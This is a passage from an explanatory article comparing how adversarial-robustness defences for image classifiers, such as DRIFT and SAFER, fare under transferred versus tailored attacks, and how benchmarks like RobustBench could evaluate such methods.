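This comparison favours DRIFT because DRIFT trains its filters partly to withstand perturbations computed on the undefended classifier, and the test uses perturbations of the same kind and maximum size. DiffPure's diffusion model was not trained on any attack. The result is still relevant to an operator who expects this kind of attacker, but it does not show which method is more robust in general.

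Guesmi and Shafique report that DRIFT also leads against tailored attacks that use BPDA and EoT. Low agreement between the filters' gradients makes it harder to find a single perturbation that fools the classifier through every filter, but does not rule one out. With only four filters, an attacker who has them can calculate all four gradients and search for such a perturbation directly. All nine defences in the 2022 study did worse in independent tests than in their developers' tests, which is a good reason to wait for an independent test of DRIFT too.

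### Protection that disappears when the attacker knows the method

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, tested the same defence against both kinds of attacker. The defence, SAFER, protects classifiers that adapt during use. It makes four randomly altered copies of each image, each with some blurring or removal of fine detail. It then compares the classifier's features for the copies and the original, discards the version that agrees least with the others, and averages the remaining predictions. Tent or a similar method then uses this average to adapt the classifier.

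In the main tests, the attacker prepares harmful images on a separate model and never sees the deployed one. The table gives average accuracy across the four image styles in PACS, when the attacker alters no images and when the attacker alters all of them:

| System | No attack | Every image attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 80% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 58% | 58% |
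| Tent | 85% | 28% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 85% | 76% |
| Tent with SAFER's copies, simple average | 84% | 77% |
| Tent with SAFER | 85% | 80% |

Tent improved the ordinary classifier by about five points when there was no attack. Under attack, it made the classifier ten points worse, because harmful images also corrupt the updates that affect later predictions. SAFER prevented almost all of this damage. Most of its benefit came from altering the images, since JPEG compression alone did nearly as well.

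On the PACS paintings, SAFER's accuracy was 73.10% against transferred images from projected gradient descent and 73.31% against images from AutoAttack, so the stronger fixed attack revealed no weakness. Koziak and Guo then attacked the deployed system directly, using EoT to average over SAFER's random alterations. Accuracy fell from about 80–84% to 13–18% with one random sample per step, and to 6–7% with eight. The starting figure is higher than the 73% in the other tests and closer to SAFER's accuracy on unaltered paintings, but the drop is large from either figure. Simple averaging of the predictions did equally badly, so the weakness lies in the random alterations and not in how SAFER combines the predictions.

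Koziak and Guo reasonably argue that transferred attacks are the realistic threat, because outsiders rarely have a deployed model's weights. But an attacker can know the method without having the weights, since SAFER's code is public. They could put SAFER around their own model, use EoT to design images against the combination, and send those images to the deployed system. This attack lies between the two that Koziak and Guo tested, and its success rate would be very useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on SAFER.

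JPEG compression shows how much a ranking depends on the attacker. It kept 76% accuracy in Koziak and Guo's test, where the attacker had only a substitute model, and 14% in Guesmi and Shafique's, where the attacker had the classifier's weights. The two tests also used different datasets and classifiers.

### Exclusion or tailored attacks

A benchmark can exclude methods that its standard attack cannot test, as RobustBench does, or include them and tailor an attack to each. Exclusion takes little work, is repeatable, and prevents entrants from gaining a place just by making the attack fail. But it leaves out most of the methods a customer could apply to a finished model, and MeanSparse shows that tailored attacks are still sometimes needed.

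Inclusion covers more methods but makes scores depend on the evaluator's skill and patience. A method that five teams have attacked for two years will probably score lower than an equally robust one released last month. Attacking a purifier also takes more compute than attacking an adversarially trained network, so an equal compute budget tests the purifier less thoroughly.

A score under tailored attack can overstate a defence's robustness but cannot understate it. If an attack lowers a defence's score to 3.7%, the defence is weak, and no later test can change that. A score of 74% shows only that the attacks tried so far have not lowered it further. Tailored attacks are therefore reliable for rejecting methods but much less reliable for choosing the best one. A certificate gives a score that no permitted attack can lower. If smoothing guarantees 45% and an attack has already reduced a purifier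 to 40%, smoothing is more robust to that kind of attack, however different the two methods are.

Including an otherwise excluded method is worthwhile if the evaluator can compare it with its own base model under several attacks. Croce and colleagues recommend steps that would have exposed most of the nine defences:

- Attack the base model, then give the defended model every altered image, including those that did not fool the base.
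- Attack both models with methods that need only scores or labels.
- Attack the whole defended system with gradients, adding BPDA or EoT where needed.
- Be suspicious if a tailored attack does less damage than a general one.

Evaluators should compare the lowest score from these attacks with the base model's score under equally strong attacks. RobustBench already ranks its entries by the strongest known attack, and it could list the methods it excludes separately in the same way, with the attacks and computation used for each. Customers who cannot retrain a model could use this list to see which wrappers have withstood a serious attempt to break them, but it would not establish whether SAFER is more robust than an adversarially trained network.
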